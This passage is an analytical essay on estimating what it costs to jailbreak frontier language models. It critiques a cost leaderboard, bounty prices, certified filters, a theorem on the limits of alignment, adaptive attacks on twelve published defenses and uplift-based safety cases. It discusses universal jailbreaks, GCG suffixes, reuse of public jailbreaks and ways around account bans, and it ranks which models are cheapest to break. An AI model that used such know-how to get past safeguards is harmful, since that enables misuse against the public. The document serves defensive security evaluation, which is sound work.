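The last term raises the cost when the successful combinations are similar. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variants of one trick amount to a single working idea, so a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is more exposed and cheaper to break. They measure the overlap between two combinations by dividing the number of techniques in both by the number in either, ignoring techniques common to the whole pool. For example, two combinations of four techniques each that share two have an overlap of 2 ÷ 6, or one-third.

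If n combinations work equally well and every pair has the same overlap r, the correction simplifies to

near-duplicate factor = 1 + (n − 1) × r

In the invented example, n = 20 and an overlap of 0.2 give a factor of 4.8, which raises the estimated cost from about $44 to about $210.

This correction is hard to justify as a cost. An attacker who draws combinations at random finds one that works about every 50 draws, whether the 20 working combinations are near-copies or completely different. The correction can also hide large changes in security. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 combinations worked, with the same overlap. The attacker would succeed after about two draws, but the correction factor of 100.8 would raise that number to 202, compared with 240 when only 20 combinations work. This part of the estimate would therefore fall by only 16%, even though 25 times as many combinations work.

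Overlap between attacks matters to the provider because a single fix might remove all the variants of one trick. Reporting the number of distinct weaknesses separately would be clearer than multiplying it into the attacker's cost.

### Prices by category

| Category | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
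| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

With screening, breaking Gemini costs two to three times as much as breaking Grok in every category where both failed. The gap between biology and the other categories is much larger. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gives two reasons for this gap in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Developers worked on biology first, and such safeguards take about a year to prepare. Dangerous biology is also easier to define than dangerous chemistry, because much of the sensitive knowledge in chemistry has ordinary industrial uses.

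The launch post gives a much lower cost for cyberattacks on Grok, $24, and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. In the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four categories in which Grok failed. The $24 is probably average spending per success, like the $58. If many of the cyber successes were similar, that average would be low but the cost would rise after the near-duplicate correction, which may be why the order reversed.

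FAR.AI's headline that costs vary "by over a hundredfold" also mixes the two measures, because the $58 is an average and the $14,200 comes from the formula. When the formula is used for both, the limit for Claude and GPT is 139 times Grok's price for chemical requests and 69 times its price for cyber requests. The gap is still large if the $14,200 is right.

### Testing the $14,200 limit

No combination worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the expected number of successes is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to replace the zero with about 3. With 1,000 combinations, the attacker would then try at least 333 on average.

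The number of attempts should depend on whether the attacker screens. If almost nothing passes the screen, as one would expect on the two best-defended models, the formula gives:

with screening: 333 × 8 ≈ 2,700 attempts

without screening: 333 × 103 ≈ 34,300 attempts

The limits for the two attackers should therefore differ by a factor of almost 13, but FAR.AI reports $14,200 for both. That would mean more than $5 per attempt for the screening attacker and a much more plausible 41 cents for the other. The appendix also shows that changing the screen from 1 attempt to 30 raises the limit only from $13,900 to $14,200, when it should rise almost 30-fold. The appendix does not explain this pattern, which would make sense if the calculation assumed that nearly every combination passes the screen.

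It also doesn't explain why the limit is the same for every model, including Grok and Gemini on biology, when the formula uses each model's own prices and token counts. Grok's random search cost about $3,650 for at least 40,000 attempts, or at most about 9 cents per attempt on average. At that price, the limit for Grok on biology would be about $3,100 even without screening.

If 41 cents is the right price for Claude and GPT, the limit for an attacker who screens would be about $1,100. The ranking would not change, because the highest screened price for Grok or Gemini is $581. But FAR.AI reserves its "strong" rating for costs above $5,000, so $1,100 would be only "moderate".

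The appendix describes the limit as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. Even with the correct dollar figure, the limit would apply to the average cost, not to each attacker's cost. If 3 combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries. The pool has more than 100 million valid combinations, so a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks.

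More seriously, the limit covers only static attacks drawn at random from this pool. UK AISI's experts often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 help with cyberattacks, although they had unusual access to its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

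Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5 either, while UK AISI found one in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200. The two groups may have faced different safeguards, though. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI says outside red teams confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Three weeks of full-time work at the same rate would cost $24,000.

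### Why a stricter threshold looks cheaper

In the appendix, the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak fell when Timm and colleagues raised the share of requests it must work on from 60% to 90%. This seems backwards, because a method that meets the 90% threshold also meets any lower one, so meeting the higher threshold can't cost less.

The main reason is that the confirmation test gets shorter. The test always has to distinguish the threshold from a success rate ten points higher. Telling 60% from 70% takes 142 attempts, but telling 90% from 100% takes only 25, because a jailbreak that never fails is easy to recognise.

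A stricter threshold should also lengthen the search, since fewer combinations pass, but the near-duplicate correction cancels much of this effect. In the invented example, suppose that raising the threshold to 90% halves the number of working combinations from 20 to 10:

| | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per combination | 17.5 | 9.7 |
| Combinations tried | 50 | 100 |
| Cost before the correction | $43.75 | $48.50 |
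| Near-duplicate factor | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Cost after the correction | $210 | $136 |

The stricter threshold costs slightly more before the correction, as it should, but about a third less afterwards. Timm and colleagues rightly note that the models rank the same at every threshold they tried, but a reader looking for the price of a more reliable jailbreak would draw the wrong conclusion from these figures.

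### What the price leaves out

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which contains the collected techniques and the software that combines and tests them. It also assumes that the attacker can tell when an attack has succeeded. FAR.AI's automated judge used a list of expected content for each request, which the researchers built from another jailbroken model's answers. An attacker without such a judge would have to build one or read thousands of responses.

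Labor can cost more than the model calls. At $200 an hour, one hour of an expert's time costs more than finding three successful attacks on Grok by random search, on average. The expert's skill therefore saves little money on a weakly defended model, where a program can guess until something works, but it is worth far more on a model where random search finds nothing.

Banned accounts would also add to the bill. At the rates in the table of successes, a random search needs about 16 combinations for Grok and 56 for Gemini. The first stage alone uses 40 attempts per combination, or roughly 635 attempts for Grok and 2,220 for Gemini. If a provider flags 5% of calls and bans an account at the third flag, as in the earlier example, an account lasts about 60 calls. The searches would then use up about 11 accounts for Grok and 37 for Gemini.

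| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on calls | $58 | $278 |
| Replacement accounts at $10 each | $110 | $370 |
| Replacement accounts at $100 each | $1,100 | $3,700 |

Gleave considers account bans weak at present because resellers sell new accounts cheaply. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit to make replacing accounts more expensive without forcing customers to prove their identity. If an attacker lost a $100 deposit with every banned account, they would spend far more on deposits than on calls. The provider would still have to detect the attacks, and attackers could avoid the deposit by using stolen accounts.

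The omissions so far all make the estimate too low, but others can make it too high. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and might need far fewer attempts than one who draws combinations at random. Each adaptive search costs more to run, but only one of them has to succeed.

Reusing a published attack can eliminate the search cost. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so anyone who found it had to pay only for the calls that used it. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their techniques instead of copying them, reasoning that providers patch widely shared prompts. That is sensible for testing well-maintained models, but their prices do not cover an attacker who tries the public versions first.

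### Bounties as market prices

A market price for jailbreaks would avoid many of these problems, because sellers would include their own labor, tools and risk in it. FAR.AI says in its launch post that its figures are not market prices. People already buy and sell zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws the developer doesn't yet know about, and Gleave thinks jailbreaks for the best-defended models are starting to resemble them. But sales of jailbreaks are mostly secret, if they happen at all, so the nearest public evidence is what companies pay in bounties.

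Someone who accepts a bounty presumably values the money more than keeping the jailbreak or selling it elsewhere, but the payment may not cover the cost of finding it. Anthropic's public challenge paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work by all participants, or about $15 an hour. Many of them must have taken part out of curiosity or for the reputation. If a criminal group had to hire people for the same hours at $200 an hour, it would pay about $740,000.

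An unclaimed bounty is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company offers $20,000 and an expert expects an attempt to take 100 hours and have a 20% chance of success. The expected payment is $4,000, or $40 an hour, so the expert may not try. The company would then learn little about whether the expert could have succeeded.

The buyer also affects the price. A company can fix the flaw after paying for it, while a criminal buyer wants a jailbreak that keeps working and that few others know about. Even developers disagree about what a jailbreak is worth. Gleave says one company may treat a universal jailbreak as top priority while another tells FAR.AI that a comparable one is "not on our roadmap". A common severity scale would make bounties easier to compare. In November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) described a proposal for such a scale from the Frontier Model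 Forum, an industry group, which would grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

### The cheapest model sets the price

An attacker who can choose among models pays the lowest price. Of FAR.AI's four models, Grok is the cheapest for an attacker who screens, at an estimated $102 for chemical requests and $206 for cyber requests. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a hundred times harder to jailbreak, these prices would not change. A fix that doubled the price of jailbreaking Grok would double the attacker's cost, but a fix that multiplied it by a hundred would only triple the cost, because the attacker would switch to Gemini.

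Attackers also had cheaper options than the four models. The leaderboard's first edition left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, and Davies reports that such models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested a newer Chinese model. It complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under a single fixed attack. Searching for an attack on such a model costs almost nothing, and an attacker who runs it on their own hardware has no account to lose.

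However, the cheapest model may not be capable enough for the attack. NIST evaluated an earlier version, Kimi K3, whose safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. An attacker with a simple task would have little reason to pay for anything better than Kimi. If the attack needs the later steps, the relevant price is that of the cheapest model that can complete them. That price will fall whenever a developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

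## What a defender can claim when any prompt is allowed

Dollar prices, expert hours and query counts describe attacks that somebody has tried. A company that publishes them usually wants to support a broader claim about attacks that nobody has tried. It could make four kinds of claim, which need very different evidence. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
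|---|---|---|
| No prompt within five edits of this request gets past the filter | A mathematical proof that applies to the filter | One such prompt that gets past |
| This attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of requests within 100 calls | A test with the full budget, enough requests and a reliable judge | A repeat test in which it succeeds on 20% |
| Testers with five years' experience need at least 40 hours | Hours and results from several such testers, including failures | One such tester who succeeds in ten hours |
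| The assistant adds less than $10 million a year in expected harm | Test results, estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they persist, and a plan for new jailbreaks | Evidence against a premise, such as ten times as many attackers as assumed |

The claim about a named attack is the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but it is also very weak. FAR.AI's limit of $14,200 is an example, since it covers only random draws from one pool of fixed attacks.

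The statement "Our testers needed 40 hours" is easy to misread as a forecast that such testers will need at least 40 hours. It is only a record of a past test, so no later test can make it false, whereas a single faster tester would refute the forecast. Customers and regulators need the forecast, but companies mostly publish records of past tests.

### What successes and failures show

An attacker who knows all the options will choose the cheapest attack that works. Suppose testers try three attacks. One succeeds after $400, and the others fail after $1,000 and $5,000. The cheapest attack therefore costs at most $400. If all three had failed, the cheapest attack could still cost $10, because it might be a fourth one the testers didn't think of. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, but failed attacks don't set a lower limit unless the testers assume something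 about the attacks they didn't try. For instance, the statistical limits from bug bounties apply to future attackers only if those attackers have similar skills to the bounty participants and try similar attacks.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry for computer security in general, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. There are only 26⁶, or about 309 million, such passwords, so a program testing a million a second could try them all in about five minutes. The lack of incidents doesn't show that the password was hard to guess, because perhaps nobody tried or the retailer blocked repeated guesses.

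A single success that used few resources may be luck, so testers have to repeat an attack to learn how much it requires on average. The resulting upper limit on what an attacker needs also applies only to the version they attacked, since a patch may block the method.

### How cryptographers get lower limits

Cryptographers face the same asymmetry, but they state lower limits. They assume that some mathematical problem is hard and prove that breaking the system would solve it. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who can break a system in T years can solve the problem in at most 10 × T years. If solving the problem takes at least a million years, breaking the system takes at least 100,000 years.

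The proof covers every attack within its model, including ones nobody has thought of. Nobody has proved that the problem takes a million years, but cryptographers believe it does because many people have looked for a faster method and failed. Herley's example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security proof relies on a hardness assumption of this kind. Herley notes that an assumption about what attackers can't do is at least falsifiable, because a successful attack would show that it's wrong.

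Such assumptions sometimes fail. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer standards that NIST designed to resist quantum computers.

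A correct proof can also fail to cover the attack that matters. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* of its contest for a new encryption standard describes DFC, a candidate whose designers had proved it secure against some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then attacked weakened versions of DFC with methods outside that model. The designers acknowledged that this type of cipher must also be secure without the component that the proof covers.

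A valid upper limit can be useless to an attacker. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on a quantum attack that an Anthropic model found against two of the new standards. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the standards' lowest security level, while trying every key of a 128-bit cipher takes 2¹²⁸. A panel of cryptographers expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but doesn't know whether it could ever become practical.

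Nobody has found a comparable basis for lower limits on the work needed to attack a language model, such as a proof that jailbreaking a chatbot would require solving a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defense that merely takes a few days of GPU time to break. A thousand processors that each sustain 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations in a day, or roughly 2⁷³. By NIST's definition, a system that took this much work to break would have a security strength of about 73 bits. A system with a strength of 128 bits would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as much work to break.

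### Certificates for small edits

Provable guarantees exist for text if the attacker may make only a few changes. Like similar guarantees for images, they ensure that no small change to the input can alter its label. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a method for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classifiers with more than two labels. Both limit the edit distance, which is the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. The method needs a fixed set of labels, so it suits a filter that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless better than a chatbot that writes free text.

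The filter makes many copies of the prompt and deletes each token in each copy with probability d. It then classifies what remains of each copy. Let s be the share of copies it labels harmful. In the simplest version, the filter flags the prompt if s is above 50%.

Now suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability d^r, a copy loses all the replaced tokens, and what remains is the same as a copy of the original prompt would be with those positions deleted. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − d^r, can give a different result. The replacements can therefore lower s by at most 1 − d^r, and the filter must still flag the altered prompt if

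s − (1 − d^r) > 50%

Replacements are the worst case, so the condition also covers insertions and deletions. With d = 90% and s = 95%, it holds for five edits, because 95% − (1 − 0.9⁵) is 54%, but fails for six, where the result is 48%. Raising s to 100% would extend the guarantee only to six edits.

The filter can't try every combination of deletions, so *CERT-ED* estimates s from random copies and uses the lower confidence limit. If 950 of 1,000 copies get the harmful label, the lower 95% limit on s is about 94%, which is still enough for five edits. The guarantee then holds with 95% confidence, and checking one prompt takes 1,000 classifications.

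The region within five edits of a prompt is very large. If the prompt has 100 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, an attacker can replace five tokens in about 2 × 10³¹ ways. *AdaptDel* (2025), which varies the deletion rate instead of fixing it, measures robustness partly by the size of this region. But translating the prompt into another language or adding a paragraph of role-play before it would almost always put it outside the region.

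GCG, the gradient-guided attack, usually adds about 20 tokens. To cover 20 edits with s = 95%, the filter would have to delete about 97% of all tokens. Hardly any harmful request would still be recognisable, so s would fall below 95%.

*RS-Del* partly addresses this problem by allowing different thresholds for different labels. If the filter flagged every prompt with s above 20%, the guarantee in the example would grow from 5 edits to 13, but the filter would also flag more harmless prompts.

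The guarantee is that the filter will give nearby prompts the same label, even if that label is wrong. If the filter wrongly accepts a harmful request, the same method can certify that it will also accept every nearby version. And since changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, the filter is also guaranteed to flag some prompts it should accept. A certificate is useful against an attacker who can change only a few tokens in a text, but a chatbot user can write a completely new prompt.

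### Prompt length as a cost

For prompts of any length, a theorem suggests that safety training can't provide a guarantee at all. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

Here P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good components give to a text, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the balance between the components:

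odds of the bad component = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt)]

A prompt that is much more typical of the bad component therefore makes the model continue like that component. Wolf and colleagues assume that α is above zero, that the bad component behaves badly after every prompt, and that the two components differ however long the prompt gets. The number β measures this difference. On average, each sentence typical of the bad component adds more than β to the log odds.

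The theorem scores behavior from −1 to +1 and assumes that the bad component never scores above some negative number γ. A prompt then exists that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

[log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4] ÷ β

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Further training that made the bad component a million times rarer would raise log(1/α) by 13.8, which adds fewer than three sentences even when β is 5. Generating 1,000 responses and showing the user only the best-behaved one would add at most about 1.4 sentences.

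In a conversation, the user needs more text in total, because each well-behaved reply shifts the odds back toward the good component. Wolf and colleagues also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using text from a copy they had trained to behave badly. The model's behavior deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the theoretical estimate. A standard safety instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence.

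The theorem requires the model to contain a component that behaves badly after every prompt. A nonzero probability of bad text doesn't show that such a component exists, because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins for the components and left to future work whether real models divide up this way. They tested traits such as agreeableness, and their score covers only the next sentence. Producing one bad sentence is much easier than producing several pages of correct technical instructions.

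Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model. But their formula gives a length that is sufficient for an attack to succeed, and they acknowledge that shorter prompts may also work. If the formula gives six sentences, a provider that limits prompts to five still has no guarantee that attacks will fail.

Length is also a poor measure of effort. Four sentences might contain 80 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 10³⁷⁶ sequences of that length. A blind search through them would be hopeless, but copying a known jailbreak takes seconds. The proof draws its prompt from the bad component, which a real attacker can't access directly, although the stand-in worked in the tests. The theorem therefore doesn't show how many queries, FLOPs or hours an attacker would need.

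The theorem also describes a fixed model without outside controls. A provider can add a separate filter that blocks a harmful response after the model has written it, and the theorem doesn't apply to the combined system unless that system meets the same assumptions. The theorem is a good reason to doubt any claim that training alone has made a behavior impossible to elicit, but it doesn't rule out making the behavior take a lot of queries, compute or human effort to elicit.

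### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

Developers can also overstate what a test against known attacks shows. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of old attacks or against general-purpose search methods run with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

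The original tests may well have been accurate for the attacks they used, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about attackers who know the defense and change their methods to get around it. On a selected set of defenses and scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defense, and that even if they fail, this doesn't prove the defense is robust.

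Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the core problem in the original evaluations was incomplete cost accounting, because the evaluations treated every query as equally expensive. That seems to be only part of the problem. Adding up FLOPs for the old attacks would have shown how much computation they used before failing, but not that better attacks existed.

Nasr and colleagues' study has the opposite gap. They assumed an attacker with ample computation because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. A defense that made attacks take a hundred times more computation would count as broken, just like one that had no effect. Evaluators could avoid both problems by adapting the attack to the defense first and then measuring its success at several budgets.

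### From red-team time to expected harm

A claim about expected harm has to connect the effort an attack takes to what attackers would do with the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example considers novices who act alone and have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts a project as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

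Experts first write a set of requests that represents what such a novice would ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the assistant would give without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

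The developer estimates the effect of account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers. During the main test, red-teamers get a notice and a time penalty in place of each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose a red-teamer spends 1.5 days per request and would be banned after every fourth request, and a new account takes two days to get. The bans add half a day per request, for a total of two days.

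Next, the developer combines the curves and extends them to more requests than the red-teamers completed. This is risky because one discovery can change the slope. At five days per request, 30 requests would take 150 days. But if a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak on day 40, after eight requests, the other 22 may take almost no extra time. The paper favors continuous testing, for example through a bug bounty, so that the developer doesn't have to extrapolate far.

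An uplift model then estimates how much harm the assistant adds. If someone makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Let E(r) be the extra days spent evading safeguards. The model assumes that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

If each request takes two extra days, an attacker who would have made one request a day needs 90 days for work that would have taken 30. The next table shows an invented case in which attackers give up after 30, 90 or 360 days.

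| Days before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 360 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Weighted average | | 0.14% | 2.05% | 0.5% |

With safeguards, an attacker who persists for 90 days has the same 0.5% chance as one who spends 30 days with an unguarded assistant. The 3% in the row for 360 days is the assumed chance after 120 days with an unguarded assistant.

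The expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage per success. With 20 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success:

no assistant: 20 × 0.14% × $100 million = $2.8 million a year

without safeguards: 20 × 2.05% × $100 million = $41 million a year

with safeguards: 20 × 0.5% × $100 million = $10 million a year

The safeguarded assistant adds $7.2 million a year, which is below a threshold of $10 million. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant, probably by mistake.)

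The model needs a correction when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took 20 days per request, 360 days of work would equal only 17 days with an unguarded assistant. The formula could then give a lower chance of success than the 1% the attacker would have with no assistant. A real attacker would stop using the assistant, so the developer should never let the estimate fall below the chance of success without it. Otherwise, safeguards could appear to prevent harm that the assistant never affected, and this false benefit could hide real harm from other attackers.

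### Testing the premises

The final figure depends heavily on estimates that no red team can provide. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the added harm would be $14.4 million and the assistant would fail the test. The paper calls its uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It recommends cautious estimates, but warns that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

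A defender would learn little about the safeguards by waiting a year to see whether harm occurs. In the invented case, the chance of a year without a successful attempt is about 90% if the safeguards work as estimated and 66% if they don't work at all.

The requests must also represent what attackers need. This is easier when a harm has one main route than when it has dozens. For a category with many routes, the paper suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or innocent-looking. If red-teamers can't get help with those, attackers probably can't get help with harder ones.

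Another premise is that the average red-teamer is more competent than the average novice and has at least equal resources and motivation. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The premise is plausible for each individual, but there are far more outsiders than red-teamers. Suppose each of ten red-teamers has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month, and each of 1,000 outsiders has a 0.1% chance. The red team then has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, while the outsiders have about a 63% chance. Many outsiders may have no harmful plans but still publish what they find.

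The argument also excludes skilled attackers, on the separate premise that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. If the assistant could also save skilled attackers a lot of time, the developer would need another set of curves and another estimate of how many of them there are.

The test system must not be better protected than the real one. The developer in the example retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. During tests, it also retrains them after every three fulfilled requests, so that a red-teamer can't use a new jailbreak on the whole set of requests before the first update. But the test will overstate the protection if the developer patches jailbreaks that it knows about only because red-teamers submitted them for grading, since real attackers don't submit theirs.

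### When someone shares a jailbreak

The uplift model assumes that attempts are independent, but a published jailbreak helps every attacker at once. In the invented example, a universal jailbreak that needs no extra time raises expected harm from $10 million to $41 million a year. The assistant would then add $38.2 million a year in expected harm, almost four times the threshold.

This increase takes time, because novices still need weeks or months to complete their projects. The paper simulates a deployment in which all safeguards suddenly stop working. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold. The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of detecting a problem, which leaves two months to spare.

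However, the simulation starts when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month starts when somebody notices it. If people first share the jailbreak privately for ten weeks, the fix could take more than 14 weeks to arrive, which is too late. To shorten this delay, the developer searches the internet for jailbreaks, pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford the price.

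The simulation also assumes that publication doesn't change how many people try, but an easy method could attract attackers who would otherwise not have bothered. If publication tripled the number of attempts, expected harm would rise toward $123 million a year instead of $41 million, and it would cross the threshold sooner. Restricting access doesn't delete answers attackers have already saved. The paper acknowledges that its approach doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, since the developer couldn't respond in time.

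### Giving testers extra advantages

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly answer the objection that testers may not represent real attackers. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they accept that a malicious user may put in much more effort than a red team, and propose to compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

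Testing a weakened filter supports a fairly strong inference about the normal one. Suppose a filter gives each prompt a risk score and normally blocks scores above 0.5, but in the test blocks only scores above 0.8. Every prompt that gets past the normal filter would also get past the weaker one. If the rest of the system is unchanged, the minimum resources needed to break the normal version must therefore be at least as great as the minimum needed to break the test version. The test doesn't establish either minimum, because the testers may have missed the most efficient attack.

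Extra knowledge is harder to convert into extra effort. For example, nobody has measured how much time the UK AI Security Institute's testers saved by reading the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety monitor. A developer could find out by randomly assigning similar testers to work with or without that information. If the informed group typically took five hours and the other group 20, the information would make those testers about four times as fast on that system. But such an advantage only helps testers pursue their own ideas faster and doesn't give them ideas they would never have had.

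Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they acknowledge that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The uplift model is one attempt to do this. Its least certain inputs are how many attackers there are, how long they persist, and how much damage they would do.
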